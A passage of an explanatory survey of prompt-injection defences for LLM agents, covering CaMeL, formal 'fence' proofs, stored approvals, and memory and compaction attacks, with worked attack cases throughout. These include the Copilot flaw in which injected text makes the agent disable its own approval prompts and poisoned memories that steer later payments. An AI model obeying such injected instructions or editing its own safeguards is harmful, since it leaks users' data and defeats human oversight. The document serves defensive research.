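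CaMeL reduced task completion much more for some kinds of task than for others. In the Slack world, the models completed 76% to 95% of tasks without CaMeL and 19% to 43% with it. In the travel world, two of the five models did equally well with and without it. The difference is probably because many travel tasks only ask for a recommendation, while most Slack tasks involve using something from a message or web page in an action. Across all four AgentDojo worlds, *SecureClaw* (2026) found that CaMeL stopped all 629 attacks but completed only 29 of the 97 ordinary tasks.

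CaMeL reduces task completion less for stronger models. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) tested systems of several agents in which each agent ran CaMeL without any policies. On a benchmark of multi-step professional tasks, CaMeL reduced the share of completed tasks by 21.6 percentage points on average across five models, but by 13.4 points for the two strongest, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. CaMeL makes tasks harder partly because the planner has to write code to handle a tool's output before receiving any. Peters-Gill and colleagues therefore had to describe the exact format of every tool's output in advance.

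On a multi-agent version of AgentDojo, CaMeL reduced the average attack success rate from 12.9% to 0.2%. GPT-5.5 resisted every attack even without CaMeL, so this benchmark can't measure how much protection CaMeL adds for that model.

The choice of policy also affects how many ordinary tasks an agent can complete. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) compared two policies on AgentDojo within one system. The agent completed 33.2% of ordinary tasks under a policy from FIDES, another label-based defence, and 62.5% under the paper's own policy, which is based on where data came from. Both policies kept attack success below 1%. Much of the loss in task completion may therefore come from particular rules rather than from labelling itself.

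Using two models may not be essential either. *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* presents TACIT, in which a single model both reads untrusted data and writes code. A type checker restricts where that code can send data. TACIT's scores on AgentDojo were comparable to CaMeL's.

### Gaps in the separation

Labels protect data only while the system keeps track of them. Garby and colleagues found that when a CaMeL program inserted an untrusted value into a longer piece of text, the result counted as trusted. They also found that a program could leak a secret through a step it skipped, as in this simplified version:

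```
rich = True
small = True

if balance > 1000000:
    small = False
if small:
    rich = False
if rich:
    send_email("attacker@example.com", "rich")
```

The balance is secret. If it is above a million, the program sets `small` to False, and CaMeL labels that value secret. The program then skips the line that would change `rich`, so `rich` never gets a secret label. The program then sends the email, which reveals that the balance is high. An injection in an incoming email cannot add these lines to the plan, because the planner never reads that message. The attacker would have to mislead the planner some other way, for instance by getting the user to paste hostile text into the request.

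Error messages can also carry information to the planner. When a program fails, CaMeL gives the planner the error so that it can rewrite the program, and the error may depend on untrusted data. CaMeL censors these messages, but Garby and colleagues note that the censoring provides no formal guarantee.

A wider gap opens when one agent gives work to another. Peters-Gill and colleagues demonstrated an attack on three agents that each ran CaMeL:

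1. A user asks a coordinating agent to send Julie a summary of the job applicants on Slack.
2. A database agent retrieves the applicants' records, one of which contains an instruction to email the data to an outside address.
3. The coordinating agent's program inserts the summary, with the hidden instruction, into a request to a notification agent.
4. The notification agent's planner treats the whole request as coming from its user, so it plans both a Slack message and the email.

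The instruction reached the third planner as part of a trusted request, although neither of the other planners saw it. Peters-Gill and colleagues solved this by dividing each request into an instruction, which may not depend on any tool's output, and a separate set of values that the receiving planner cannot read. In their tests, no attack succeeded after this change, but task completion fell by another 3.2 percentage points on average.

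Labels can also be accurate about the source and still give the wrong protection. *The Devil is in the Context* (Chang, Nikolić and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a company whose system trusts all email from its own staff. A dishonest employee can send the same injection as an outsider, and a rule that restricts only untrusted sources will not stop it.

### Privileges that need neither shrink nor return

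An agent needs a fence or a temporary drop when the same model reads untrusted text and holds privileges. In the two-model design, the planner stays untainted, so it can keep its tools, and the quarantined model has no privileges to restore. If Monday's newsletter contains an instruction to send money, the instruction stays in a stored value that the planner never reads. When the user asks for a payment on Tuesday, the planner writes a new plan from that request alone.

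This works only if the software also keeps the newsletter's summary out of the planner's context. If the software adds everything the user has seen to the conversation history and passes that history to the planner, the instruction can still reach the planner on Tuesday.

The policy makes the remaining decision, whether a particular value may go into a particular call, just before the call happens. If the policy asks the user about an unfamiliar account, the user's approval works like a grant for one payment. CaMeL's designers acknowledge that somebody has to write and maintain the policies, and that users may tire of approving requests.

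Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe a related option, context minimisation, which removes text from the context once it has served its purpose. In their example, a customer asks a chatbot for a quote on a new car and adds an instruction to give a large discount. The model translates the request into a database query. The software deletes the customer's message before showing the model the results, so the instruction is no longer in the context when the model writes the quote.

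One model can do both steps here, but the software must delete the hostile text from the model's context before the step that the attacker wants to influence. The software must also check or delete whatever the model wrote while that text was in its context.

### When the next step depends on what the agent reads

A CaMeL plan can include branches, such as paying a late fee if an email says the bill is overdue. An attacker who writes "overdue" in the email can trigger the payment but cannot add a new step to the plan. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this attack branch steering, and their change to CaMeL does not prevent it.

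The planner has to foresee much more when an agent operates a computer through its screen, because any click may open an unexpected window. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026), the average plan for such tasks contained about 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with 5 calls and 4 branches in CaMeL's plans for AgentDojo. About 24 of those 40 branches depended on a model's answer, so an attacker who controls something on the screen has many more choices to influence.

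For some requests, the whole plan depends on a document's contents. One AgentDojo task asks the agent to read a landlord's notice and follow its instructions precisely. In Garby and colleagues' tests with the policies off, the planner sometimes wrote a program that could carry out whatever tool calls the file specified. The attacker's text then determined the actions, as it would in an agent with a single model.

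Ma and colleagues found that such open-ended tasks, for which a fixed plan is hardest to write, are also the easiest to attack. AgentDojo's standard injection succeeded against GPT-4o-mini without a defence in 87.5% of cases where the user left the choice of action to a document, compared with 43.3% where the user specified everything.

### When the attacker controls only the payee

Paying a bill is less open-ended, because the user chooses the action and the document supplies only the payee and the amount. It still conflicts with a strict rule against payments that use untrusted values. Garby and colleagues built an agent, Randori, whose planner can explicitly mark an untrusted value as acceptable for a payment, but must do so before the agent reads the document. With one model, Qwen3.7-plus, Randori completed 75% of the banking tasks with this feature and 62.5% without it. AgentDojo's task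 of paying a bill from a file was impossible without the feature.

Two of the 1,296 attacks on Randori succeeded. In both, the user had told the agent to read a file and make the payment described in it, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents with a different payment request. A label shows that the account number came from the file, but not whether the bill is genuine. Garby and colleagues report that the same kind of attack was one of only two that succeeded in CaMeL's original evaluation, and that CaMeL's designers consider it outside the threats CaMeL is meant to stop.

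## Proofs about when an agent's tools may be given back

Tests of CaMeL and Randori can cover only the attacks that somebody tried. In November 2026 Dongol, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, published two studies that use mathematical proof instead. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* deals with leaks of the user's data, and *Relativising Integrity and Robustness* deals with actions the user never asked for. Under stated conditions, they prove when a monitor can return tools to an agent, regardless of how the attacker words the injection or how readily the model follows it.

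Dongol produced the proofs with help from Claude Code and checked them in Isabelle/HOL, a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows from earlier ones, so a mistake in the reasoning is unlikely. Isabelle cannot check whether the definitions describe real agents, so any doubts about the results mostly concern the definitions.

### Comparing an agent with one that never obeys

Both studies cover agents that, like CaMeL, follow a trusted plan fixed before they read anything untrusted. The plan is a list of commands that read data, call tools, compute values, choose between branches or start a fresh session. Trusted software runs the commands, using the model for steps that need it, such as summarising an email. A monitor decides whether to allow untrusted reads as well as tool calls.

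If the model follows an injected instruction in its context, the agent departs from its plan to make the injected call, then resumes the plan. Dongol assumes that the attacker can choose which texts the model treats as instructions and at which steps it follows them. The injected call can include any private data in the agent's memory. No real model is this easy to inject, so a guarantee that holds under this assumption doesn't depend on how well a model resists injection. Defences that only mark untrusted text fail under it, because the attacker can choose a model that ignores the marks.

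A leak is hard to define. Under the classical rule, noninterference, nothing the attacker receives may depend on the user's private data. But if Alice has told her assistant to send her calendar to anyone who requests a meeting, the assistant breaks that rule whenever it follows her instruction.

Dongol therefore compares the agent with a reference agent, which runs the same plan under the same monitor but never obeys untrusted text. A leak is a pair of runs of the real agent in which the attacker sends the same content and Alice's private data differ, and the attacker sees different results and can tell the two sets of data apart. The real agent has relative security if, for every such leak, some content from the attacker also makes the reference agent produce different results for the same two sets of data.

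Suppose an email to the calendar assistant says "send your calendar" without asking for a meeting. The model obeys, and the attacker gets the calendar. This doesn't violate relative security, because a genuine meeting request would have made the reference send the calendar too. If the email also asks for a password reset code in the agent's memory and the model sends it, the agent does violate relative security, because no email makes the reference send the code.

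The definition allows an injection to leak a secret faster than the plan would. Suppose the plan replies to each email by stating whether it contains Alice's PIN. Given any two possible PINs, an attacker can email one and tell from the reply which of the two is Alice's, so the reference leaks every pair. The definition therefore counts the agent as relatively secure even if an injection makes it send the whole PIN at once. Dongol also gives a stricter definition that rejects this example, and proves that a fence satisfies it.

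### The update rule

The monitor keeps a set C of the tools the agent may use at that moment, and it denies any request for a tool outside C. Three rules determine how C changes:

```
trusted input v:          C becomes C ∪ grant(v)
allowed untrusted read:   C becomes C \ R
any other step:           C stays the same
```

R is a fixed set of tools that the designer chooses, and an untrusted read removes all of them from C. The monitor removes them without looking at the content, so nothing in an email can affect which tools the agent loses. A trusted input, such as a new request from the user, adds the tools in grant(v), which may be empty. These rules resemble the low-water-mark rule, except that a trusted input can restore what the read removed.

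In Dongol's simplest example, an agent starts with two tools, Inbox for reading mail and Fetch for requesting web pages. Alice asks for a summary of an email, and the agent first looks up her account number. The email contains an instruction to fetch the attacker's web address with the account number added to it.

| Step | R is empty | R contains Fetch |
|---|---|---|
| The agent looks up the account number | C = {Inbox, Fetch} | C = {Inbox, Fetch} |
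| The agent reads the email | C = {Inbox, Fetch} | C = {Inbox} |
| The model obeys and calls Fetch | Allowed, and the attacker gets the number | Denied |
| The agent shows Alice the summary | Done | Done |

The plan never uses Fetch, so here the protection costs Alice nothing.

### The fence theorem

The update rule describes both temporary and permanent drops, depending on what grant(v) contains. It becomes a fence under two conditions:

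- R contains every tool that an injection can call.
- No trusted input grants any tool in R.

Dongol proves that an agent behind such a fence is relatively secure regardless of its plan, which texts the model obeys, or when it obeys them. A hijacked model may try any tool it has, so a designer who leaves a tool out of R gets no guarantee against injections that call it.

The theorem also assumes limits on what an injection can do and what the attacker can see. Each injected instruction that the model obeys is a single tool call, and the agent doesn't store its result. The steps at which the model obeys are fixed in advance, so they cannot depend on a secret or a refusal it has seen. The attacker sees the contents and order of the calls that reach it, but not their timing. The comparison covers only runs in which the same number of calls reach the attacker between reads, so it can miss a secret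 that affects only the number of calls. If the agent may run forever, the model must not keep obeying injected instructions forever, because the plan would then never continue.

The surrounding software must also meet several assumptions. All calls and untrusted reads must go through the monitor, which handles them one at a time. The attacker must not be able to write to trusted sources, so a calendar that accepts invitations from outsiders is not a trusted source. Showing Alice an answer must not load an image from the attacker's server, as happened in EchoLeak.

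The attacker must not see refusals either. Suppose a private setting determines whether the agent may use a certain internal tool, and an injection makes the agent try it. If the attacker sees an error message naming the refused tool, they learn the setting, even though the monitor blocked the call.

### How the proof works

The proof follows the real agent and the reference side by side and shows that three statements remain true at every step:

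1. Both agents are at the same place in the plan, with the same memory and context.
2. Both monitors hold the same set C.
3. If the context contains untrusted text, C contains no tool in R.

All three statements are true at the start, when the context is empty. A step of the plan keeps them true, because both agents take the same step and both monitors make the same decision. An untrusted read adds text to the context, but it also removes R from C, so the third statement stays true.

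The remaining case is an injected call, which the model can make only if the context contains untrusted text. The third statement implies that C then contains no tool in R, so the monitor denies the call. The denial changes neither the agent's place in the plan nor C. The reference waits for a step, and the statements remain true.

Every run of the real agent therefore matches a run of the reference with the same private data, the same content from the attacker and the same visible calls. If the attacker can tell two runs of the real agent apart, the matching runs of the reference differ in the same way, so both agents leak the same information. The argument doesn't use any details of the plan, so one proof covers every plan.

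The proof requires denials to leave the monitor unchanged. It would not cover a monitor that withdrew all tools after three refused calls, though such a monitor might seem safer. An attacker could use an injection to trigger three refusals and so change what happens to the plan's own calls.

### Where to put the lock

A plan can also remove tools itself. In another group of examples, the agent can send messages with a tool called Send, and the plan can call Lock to remove Send for the rest of the run. The plan has to read an email from the attacker and a secret belonging to Alice.

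| Position of the lock | Result |
|---|---|
| Before the email | Holds against every single-call injection |
| After the email but before the secret | Fails, because an injection can first send private data already in memory |
| After both | Fails, because an injection can first send the secret |

Locking just before the agent reads the secret removes Send before the secret is in memory, but the agent may already have other private data, for instance from an earlier session.

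The idea of relative security comes from research on processors that predict what a program will do next and run those instructions early. Attacks such as Spectre exploit this to leak data, and a barrier placed just before the leaking instructions can stop them. A barrier in the corresponding place in an agent comes too late, because the injection supplies its own leaking call and the model can make that call at any time after reading the injection.

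The agent's first untrusted read may also come before the user has asked for anything. In a reported attack on agents that use MCP, a malicious server hides an instruction in a tool description. The agent's software loads the description into the context when a session starts, so the fence has to close then. In Dongol's model of the attack, the fence leaves the user, Alice, only the tool that mails her intended recipient. Removing only the malicious server's tools would not be enough, because the hidden instruction can be to send Alice's message to the attacker with a trusted mail tool.

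### Returning tools in a loop

A fence lasts for the rest of the run, which is a problem for an assistant that handles one request after another. Dongol examines a loop that returns the tools whenever a new trusted report arrives:

1. Monday's report arrives and grants the agent two tools, Send and Post. The agent posts the report to Alice's own workspace.
2. The agent reads an email that contains an instruction to send the report to the attacker. The read removes both tools.
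3. Tuesday's report arrives and grants both tools again. Monday's email is still in the context.
4. The model obeys the email and sends Tuesday's report to the attacker.

The loop fails for the same reason as the assistant with Monday's newsletter, even though only a trusted event restored the tools. The proof's third statement is false after step 3 because the context contains untrusted text and C contains Send.

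Dongol repairs the loop by starting each round with a fresh session and letting only that session return the tools, so the context is empty when the agent regains Send. The fence theorem extends to this arrangement for loops that never end, provided the model cannot obey forever. The agent can keep Monday's email in memory as data for the plan, since the model can obey only what is in its context. If the model reads the saved email again, the monitor must treat that as another untrusted read. The guarantee fails if the model retains anything else from the old session.

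### Approving a tool or an exact call

A user's approval can restore a privilege in the same session, while the hostile text is still in the context. Whether this is safe depends on what the approval covers.

Suppose the agent reads an email, Alice approves a reply, and the agent sends it. In one version, her approval allows the next use of Send, whatever the message. The email contains an injected instruction to send Alice's private notes to the attacker. If the model follows it after Alice approves the reply but before the agent sends that reply, the monitor allows the call and the attacker gets the notes. The injected call uses up the approval, so the monitor then denies Alice's reply.

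In the other version, the approval covers the exact message and works once. The monitor denies the injected call unless it sends exactly the reply Alice approved, in which case the attacker receives the same message as in an honest run. Dongol proves that this version is relatively secure if injections can only call Send, the model can't obey them forever, and the attacker can't observe timing.

The timing condition matters because the guarantee depends on what the attacker can observe. If the private notes happen to match the approved reply, the injected call sends that reply one step early. An attacker who notices this learns that the two are the same, which is a small leak.

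A temporary drop in privileges can thus end safely within a tainted session if Alice approves the exact call. But the proof treats her approval as a trusted input, so it does not cover cases where a false email misleads her into approving the call.

A limit on the number of calls has the same weakness as approval of a tool. Suppose the monitor allows one use of Send per run. If the plan reads the attacker's email before it sends its reply, an injection can use that one call to send the reset code. If the plan sends its message first, no call is left for the injection. A limit therefore works as a permanent drop only if the agent has used it up before the first untrusted read.

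### From leaks to unwanted actions

Relative security does not cover an injected payment that reveals no private data. In the second study, Dongol therefore defines relative integrity, which concerns what an attacker can make the agent do. For each run, Dongol records the trusted inputs and the allowed tool calls in the order they happen. If two runs have the same trusted inputs but different records, something else, normally the attacker's text, must have changed what the agent did. The agent has relative integrity if the reference can produce each of those records from the same trusted inputs, possibly after reading different untrusted text.

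Dongol illustrates this with an agent that has to pay the invoice in Bob's latest email. In each case the model follows every instruction in the invoice.

| Invoice | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| An ordinary invoice | Accepted | The reference makes the same payment |
| It says to change the payee to Mallory | Accepted | An invoice that named Mallory as payee would have the same effect on the reference |
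| It says to pay Mallory £1,000 as well | Rejected | The reference never pays twice |
| It says to delete Bob's email afterwards | Rejected | The reference never deletes anything in this task |

The second verdict means that relative integrity does not protect the bill-paying assistant from a changed account number. Dongol does not count an attack that works equally well on the reference, because the flaw is in the plan. The designer has to fix the plan, for instance by having it pay only the user's saved contacts. Once the agent has relative integrity, the designer needs to prove a check like this only for the reference, and it then also holds for every run of the real agent whose record the attacker can change.

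The order of events matters too. Suppose Alice asks for a payment and later sends a cancellation. If an injection delays the payment until after the cancellation, the agent has received the same inputs and made the same payment as in an honest run. The error is visible in the order, because the reference would not have paid after the cancellation.

The lock, loop, approval and call-limit examples get the same verdicts for unwanted actions as for leaks. Other cases pass only one of the tests:

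| Case | Relative security | Relative integrity |
|---|---|---|
| An agent that answers every email with the calendar, and an injection makes it answer twice | Holds | Fails |
| An agent that may fetch only one harmless web page, and an injection makes it fetch that page | Holds | Fails |
| A quarantined model without labels, and an injection puts private notes into its answer | Fails | Holds |
| EchoLeak | Fails | Holds |

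An agent can pass both tests and still be unsafe. Suppose a support desk's agent asks a quarantined model whether an email contains the customer's credential, and sends the order details if the model answers yes. An attacker could write "you have verified me" in the email, get the model to answer yes, and receive the order details.

The reference also lets an attacker test guesses at the credential, so relative security holds. An honest customer with the right credential gets the same reply, so relative integrity also holds. But the attacker's one email works for every customer, which no single email does with the reference. Dongol's third property, relative robustness, rules out the attack because it requires the same runs of the reference to match both the leak and the actions.

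Something similar happened in Tensor Trust, an online game in which players write prompts to protect an account with an access code. Players tried the input "[correct password]" on 77 working defences, and it broke 43 of them. A fence would stop this attack on the support desk only by blocking every reply. It would be better to let the model extract the credential from the email and have ordinary code compare it with the right one.

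The fence theorem extends easily to unwanted actions. Its proof already matches each run of the real agent with one run of the reference that takes the same steps except for the denied calls, so the two runs have the same record of inputs and actions. Under the same conditions, a fence therefore gives relative security, relative integrity and relative robustness.

### The banking case and the price of a fence

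Dongol applies these results to the AgentDojo task of paying a bill from a file. The benchmark's code, which *PEAR* (2025) reprints, counts the task as complete only if the agent pays 98.70 to one particular account. In the attack, the file also contains an instruction to send money to the attacker.

The injected payment reveals nothing the attacker didn't already know, so relative security holds. Relative integrity fails because the real agent pays twice, first the attacker and then the bill. The reference pays at most once, since the plan contains one payment command and never returns to it.

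| Rule | Honest bill | Extra payment to the attacker | Extra payment to a known payee |
|---|---|---|---|
| No restriction | Paid | Goes through | Goes through |
| Fence on payments | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked |
| List of known payees | Paid | Blocked | Goes through |

Blocking the honest bill doesn't count as a failure in the proof, because the reference runs under the same monitor and the fence blocks the bill there too. By this standard, a monitor that denies every call is perfectly secure, so designers have to test separately whether the agent can still do its job.

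With a list of the user's known payees, the agent can pay the honest bill. Dongol proves that, with this list, all three properties hold against injections that try to pay an account outside it. An injection can still make the agent pay a listed supplier twice. Limiting the agent to one payment would prevent this, but the injection could use that payment first on a different listed supplier, leaving the honest bill unpaid.

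The same drawback appears in Dongol's model of a reported attack on an agent connected to GitHub, where programmers share code. An attacker filed an issue containing instructions in Alice's public repository. The agent followed them and published private data in a pull request, which is a proposed change to the code. Removing the agent's tool for creating pull requests when it reads an issue would stop the attack. But Alice had asked the agent to deal with her open issues, and it may need a pull request to fix one.

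Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, acknowledge that provable defences appear to lower task completion. But they argue that the usual tests don't measure how much these defences reduce the need for human oversight. The payee list, for example, lets the agent pay known suppliers without asking. A block on payments offers no such benefit when the task is to pay a bill from a file.

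### Injected programs

The fence theorem covers injections that make single calls. In a wider model, Dongol lets an injection run a small program, which can defeat a fence without calling any tool. Suppose the plan reads a secret and an email from an attacker, then sends the email's text back to the attacker. The fence removes Fetch but leaves Send, because the plan still has to send the reply. The injected program overwrites the stored text of the email with the secret. When the plan sends the stored text, the attacker receives the secret.

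The monitor denied nothing because the only call was one the plan was supposed to make. The fence works again if the injected program runs in a sandbox that discards its changes to stored values, so that the plan still sends the original email. The fence must also cover reads. If the attacker runs two web pages, a program can read one page when a secret bit is 0 and the other when it is 1. The attacker learns the bit by seeing which page the agent requests.

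For real agents, this means removing tools is not enough if the model can still change files or variables that a privileged step uses later.

### Agents without a fixed plan

The theorem also excludes agents whose model chooses every call, because without a fixed plan there is no reference to compare them with. This leaves out many of the agents people use. In *Harness Engineering*, Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues (2026) examined the source code of eleven coding agents, including Claude Code and Codex, and found that all of them are built around a loop that alternates between running the model and carrying out an action. *Understanding the Architecture of Coding Agents* (2026) presents such a loop in 18 lines of code, with the model choosing the next tool on each pass.

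A monitor can still remove tools from these agents, and it can block a payment no matter who chose it. But when the model chooses every call, hostile text can influence any call the monitor still allows, and the theorem guarantees nothing about those calls.

Proofs for such agents need a different standard. *Agenra* (2026) describes a monitor with a verified core that checks each call against rules the application has installed. The agent is guaranteed not to break those rules, even if the model deliberately tries, but the guarantee does not prevent harmful calls that the rules allow.

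Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues (2026), in *APPA*, built a monitor that works with ordinary agent loops. It labels the agent's context with how far the system trusts the content and who may see it. Reading can only make the label more restrictive. They prove that once the label blocks a call, no further reading can unblock it. A person, a fixed rule or a second model can make an exception, but only for one exact call, and the exception leaves the label unchanged. This is similar to Dongol's approval of exact calls, but the proofs differ.

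The agent can also avoid the restriction by reading risky material in a temporary branch. The branch starts with a copy of the agent's context, reads the material and returns an answer from a fixed set of allowed values. The main session never receives the material, so it keeps its tools. Kravchenko and colleagues tested two sets of tasks and saw no successful attack in 1,320 runs with the monitor on. Utility scores were between 64.2% and 91%. A hijacked branch can still return a false answer from the allowed set, so the designer has to decide whether to trust that answer in a privileged call.

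## Approvals and memories that outlast a task

Dongol's result for fresh sessions holds only if the model keeps nothing else from the old session, but many agents are built to keep information between sessions. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) surveys agents that carry state from one task to the next, such as a coding assistant that keeps a project's conventions for weeks. Stored state saves an agent from repeating work and lets it adapt to its user without retraining. It can also authorise an action long after the reason for allowing it has gone. Ding and colleagues classified 435 works and found more on how agents accumulate and retrieve state than on how they govern it or give it up.

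Two kinds of stored state can undo a privilege drop. The first is a standing permission, such as a user's "always allow", which stays in force between tasks. It lets a later task use a privilege without anyone deciding that the task should have it. The second is text stored in memories, saved files and summaries of earlier conversation. This text can carry an attacker's instruction into a session that has just regained its tools.

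### How coding agents store an approval

Coding agents normally ask the user before they run a command. When Claude Code asks to run "npm test", which runs a project's tests, the user can approve it once or choose "Yes, and don't ask again", which covers every command that begins with "npm test". According to Anthropic's documentation, the second choice saves a rule in the project's folder that applies to all future sessions in that project, while approvals for editing files last only until the session ends. The saved rules take effect even if the user hasn't confirmed that the project is trustworthy, because Anthropic treats the file that holds them as the user's own rather than as part of the project's code.

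In *When Consent Outlives Context*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined the source code of eight other coding agents and tested how each one matches a new action against old approvals. Four of the agents store approvals that later tasks can reuse. To measure how quickly these approvals add up, the researchers approved the actions in a series of ordinary command-line tasks, then counted how many actions from other tasks would have needed approval at the start but no longer did.

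| Agent | What one stored approval covers | Actions that no longer need approval after 64 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Goose | The whole tool, such as any shell command | 100% |
| Gemini CLI | Any command with the same name | 84% |
| Codex | Any command that begins with the same words | 12% |
| OpenCode | The exact command, within one project | 11% |

Goose reached 100% after a single task. Of the remaining agents, Cline and Continue rely on general settings, OpenHands keeps an approval for one conversation, and Aider stores only refusals.

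The stored record of an approval contains less than the user saw. Suppose a user approves "chmod 644 note.txt", which changes who may read one file. Gemini CLI stores only "chmod", so the approval also covers a command that loosens permissions on every file in the folder. Codex stores more of the command but not the project or the task, so an approval given in one project also applies in the next.

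### What stored approvals add to an attack

Zhang and colleagues measured how earlier approvals affect prompt injection, using 508 AgentDojo cases and six models. Before each attack, they gave the agent the approvals from up to 64 harmless tasks, which they did not choose to suit the attack. When each approval covered a whole tool, attack success rose most for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, by 35.1 percentage points. It rose by 0.4 points for Llama 3.3 and stayed at zero for Claude Sonnet 5, because these two models hardly ever attempted the attacker's action.

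The rate is the product of three others. For GPT-4.1 after 64 tasks, these were:

attempts × no approval needed × attacker's goal achieved = 0.408 × 0.995 × 0.687 = 27.9%

Without stored approvals, GPT-4.1 attempted the harmful action at a rate of 0.368, nearly as often as with them. The middle factor changed most, from zero to almost one, because the software around the model had stopped asking for approval, not because the model had become easier to hijack.

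Narrower approvals helped a great deal:

| What the system keeps from each approval | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|
| The tool | 27.9% | 35.1% |
| The tool and a general destination, such as an email domain | 8.8% | 11.6% |
| The tool and the exact recipient, account or file | 2.9% | 2.6% |
| Nothing | 0% | 0% |

The zeros in the last row follow from the test's design, because every attack needed an action outside the user's task and the test software refused any action that needed a new approval. In effect, Zhang and colleagues assumed that the user never approves a hostile request.

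They also ran live tests with Codex, Gemini CLI and Goose on 55 command-line cases. Stored approvals raised attack success by 24.9 points on average. The effect was largest in Goose and small in Codex. Even an approval for one exact command can be too broad, because it doesn't cover everything the command depends on. As in the OpenClaw flaw, the approval still matches after somebody rewrites the script that the command runs.

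A stricter option is to set new permissions for each task. Progent, a monitor that has a model turn the user's request into a list of permitted calls, reduced GPT-4.1's rate to 0.4%. A rule that confined every approval to the current task reduced the rate to zero, but also removed the convenience that stored approvals are meant to provide.

### An agent that could edit its own approvals

A stored approval is usually a line in a file, and coding agents can edit files. In 2025 the security blog Embrace The Red found that GitHub Copilot, working as an agent in the code editor VS Code, could change the settings file that determined whether it had to ask for approval. The flaw has the identifier CVE-2025-53773. Embrace The Red's *GitHub Copilot* describes the attack:

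1. Copilot reads hidden instructions in a source file, a web page or some other content.
2. Following them, it adds a line to the settings file that switches off the approval prompts.
3. The change takes effect at once, and Copilot runs the attacker's command without asking.

The prompts seemed to leave each decision to the user, but the agent could cause the event that removed the prompts. Similarly, code injected into a setuid program can reverse the program's temporary drop in privileges.

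STAR Labs' *GitHub Copilot and Visual Studio* (2025) rates the flaw's severity at 7.8 out of 10 and lists an official fix from August 2025, with no known exploitation. Copilot now applies a check before it edits sensitive files, including this one. GitHub's November advisory, *Sensitive file editing guard bypass* (2025), reports that the check covered changes to existing files but not the creation of new ones, so a hijacked agent could still get around it. Version 0.32.5 of Copilot Chat fixed this.

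Codex, Gemini CLI and Goose also keep their approvals in files. To protect such a file, a designer has to block every way of writing to it, including shell commands, because a check in the editing tool doesn't stop a shell command from changing the file.

### How memory carries an injection into a new session

An agent with long-term memory saves notes during or after a session, and its software adds the relevant ones to the context of later sessions. Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*, describe four ways in which an attacker's text can get into these notes:

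- The text tells the agent to save something, and it does.
- The agent has a general instruction to save useful information, and the text looks useful.
- The software condenses a long conversation into notes, and the text survives.
- The agent turns a completed task into a reusable procedure that includes a step the attacker added.

The text does not have to contain an instruction. In one example, a document about a company's network says that staff normally re-enter their passwords at a web address that belongs to the attacker. The agent saves this as a fact and later gives the address to an employee who asks about a connection problem.

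Dash and colleagues built 3,240 test cases and ran them on two agents, OpenClaw and Hermes, both using the model GPT-OSS-120B. In each case the agent did a task that exposed it to the attacker's text. They then used a second model to check whether the attacker's message had reached the agent's memory, and asked a related question in a new session to see whether the agent would recall it.

| | OpenClaw | Hermes |
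|---|---|---|
| The attacker's message reached memory | 34% | 67% |
| It influenced a later session, once in memory | 17% | 65% |

With each kind of attack weighted equally, the whole chain worked in about 5% of cases on OpenClaw and 43% on Hermes. The difference is largely because Hermes saves notes more readily and loads them into every new session, whereas OpenClaw loads a note only when the agent searches its memory. Plain false facts reached memory in 8% of cases on OpenClaw and 65% on Hermes.

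The best of the four injection filters that Dash and colleagues tried detected 84% of these attacks when the message had obvious signs, such as a command to save something, but only 43% when it read like ordinary information. Retraining or adapting the filters brought little improvement. A filter cannot detect a false statement from its wording if a true one would be worded the same way.

### How long a poisoned memory lasts

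*MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) measured attacks across sessions by joining AgentDojo's tasks into 155 longer sequences. Each task runs in a fresh session, and only the memory system carries information forward. The attacker only adds text to a single tool result, normally in the first session. The text might claim, for example, that the user wants a copy of every invoice sent to a certain address.

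Yang and colleagues compared five memory systems, using GPT-5.6 Luna as the agent. The table covers sequences whose tasks all belong to one AgentDojo world. The last column shows the results after another model improved the attacker's text for each memory system.

| Memory system | Later tasks that retrieved the attacker's text | Later tasks in which the agent acted on it | The same, with improved text |
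|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 90% | 21% | 44% |
| Memora | 86% | 20% | 30% |
| Letta | 65% | 15% | 46% |
| Mem0 | 57% | 8% | 21% |
| Graphiti | 33% | 8% | 9% |

These rates are per task, but an attacker who wants a single payment needs to succeed only once. The agent acted on the improved text at least once in 71% of the sequences with A-MEM and in 30% with Graphiti.

Other memories can crowd out the attacker's text. When Yang and colleagues first filled the memory with about 48 sessions of ordinary conversation, the agent acted on the text in at most 5.3% of later tasks, and never with Letta. With Memora, however, the agent still acted on it at least once in 45% of the sequences.

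Deleting the original poisoned note may not remove the attack. When an agent follows the note, the memory system may save a record of what the agent did, and that record repeats the attacker's request. With A-MEM and the improved text, 63% of the retrievals that contained the attacker's message included such a later copy. Starting a new session clears the context but not the memory, so a system that restores tools at the start of every session may restore them to an agent that is about to read the attacker's text.

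### When a summary replaces the user's request

An injection can also return within a single session. A model can read only a limited amount of text at once. When a conversation approaches that limit, the agent's software uses a model to summarise the earlier part and continues from the summary, a process called context compaction.

Fei, Fei and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction*, studied its effect on monitors such as Progent, which derive an agent's permissions from the user's latest message. They recorded 1,108 automatic compactions in Claude Code and Codex. Every time, the software inserted the summary as a message from the user, which is where such a monitor looks for the request. One of their banking examples shows the consequence:

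1. The user asks how much they spent in March.
2. The agent reads a list of transactions, one of which contains an instruction to pay the attacker. The model tries to obey, but Progent refuses because the question does not call for a payment.
3. The conversation grows too long, and a model summarises it. The summary lists the blocked payment as unfinished work.
4. The user asks the agent to continue. Progent derives new permissions from the summary, and they include one payment to the attacker's account.

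Progent had removed the right privilege, then restored it because of a summary that the attacker had influenced. The summary gave the attacker permission for a payment, whereas corrupted connection state in OpenSSH usually gives an attacker nothing new.

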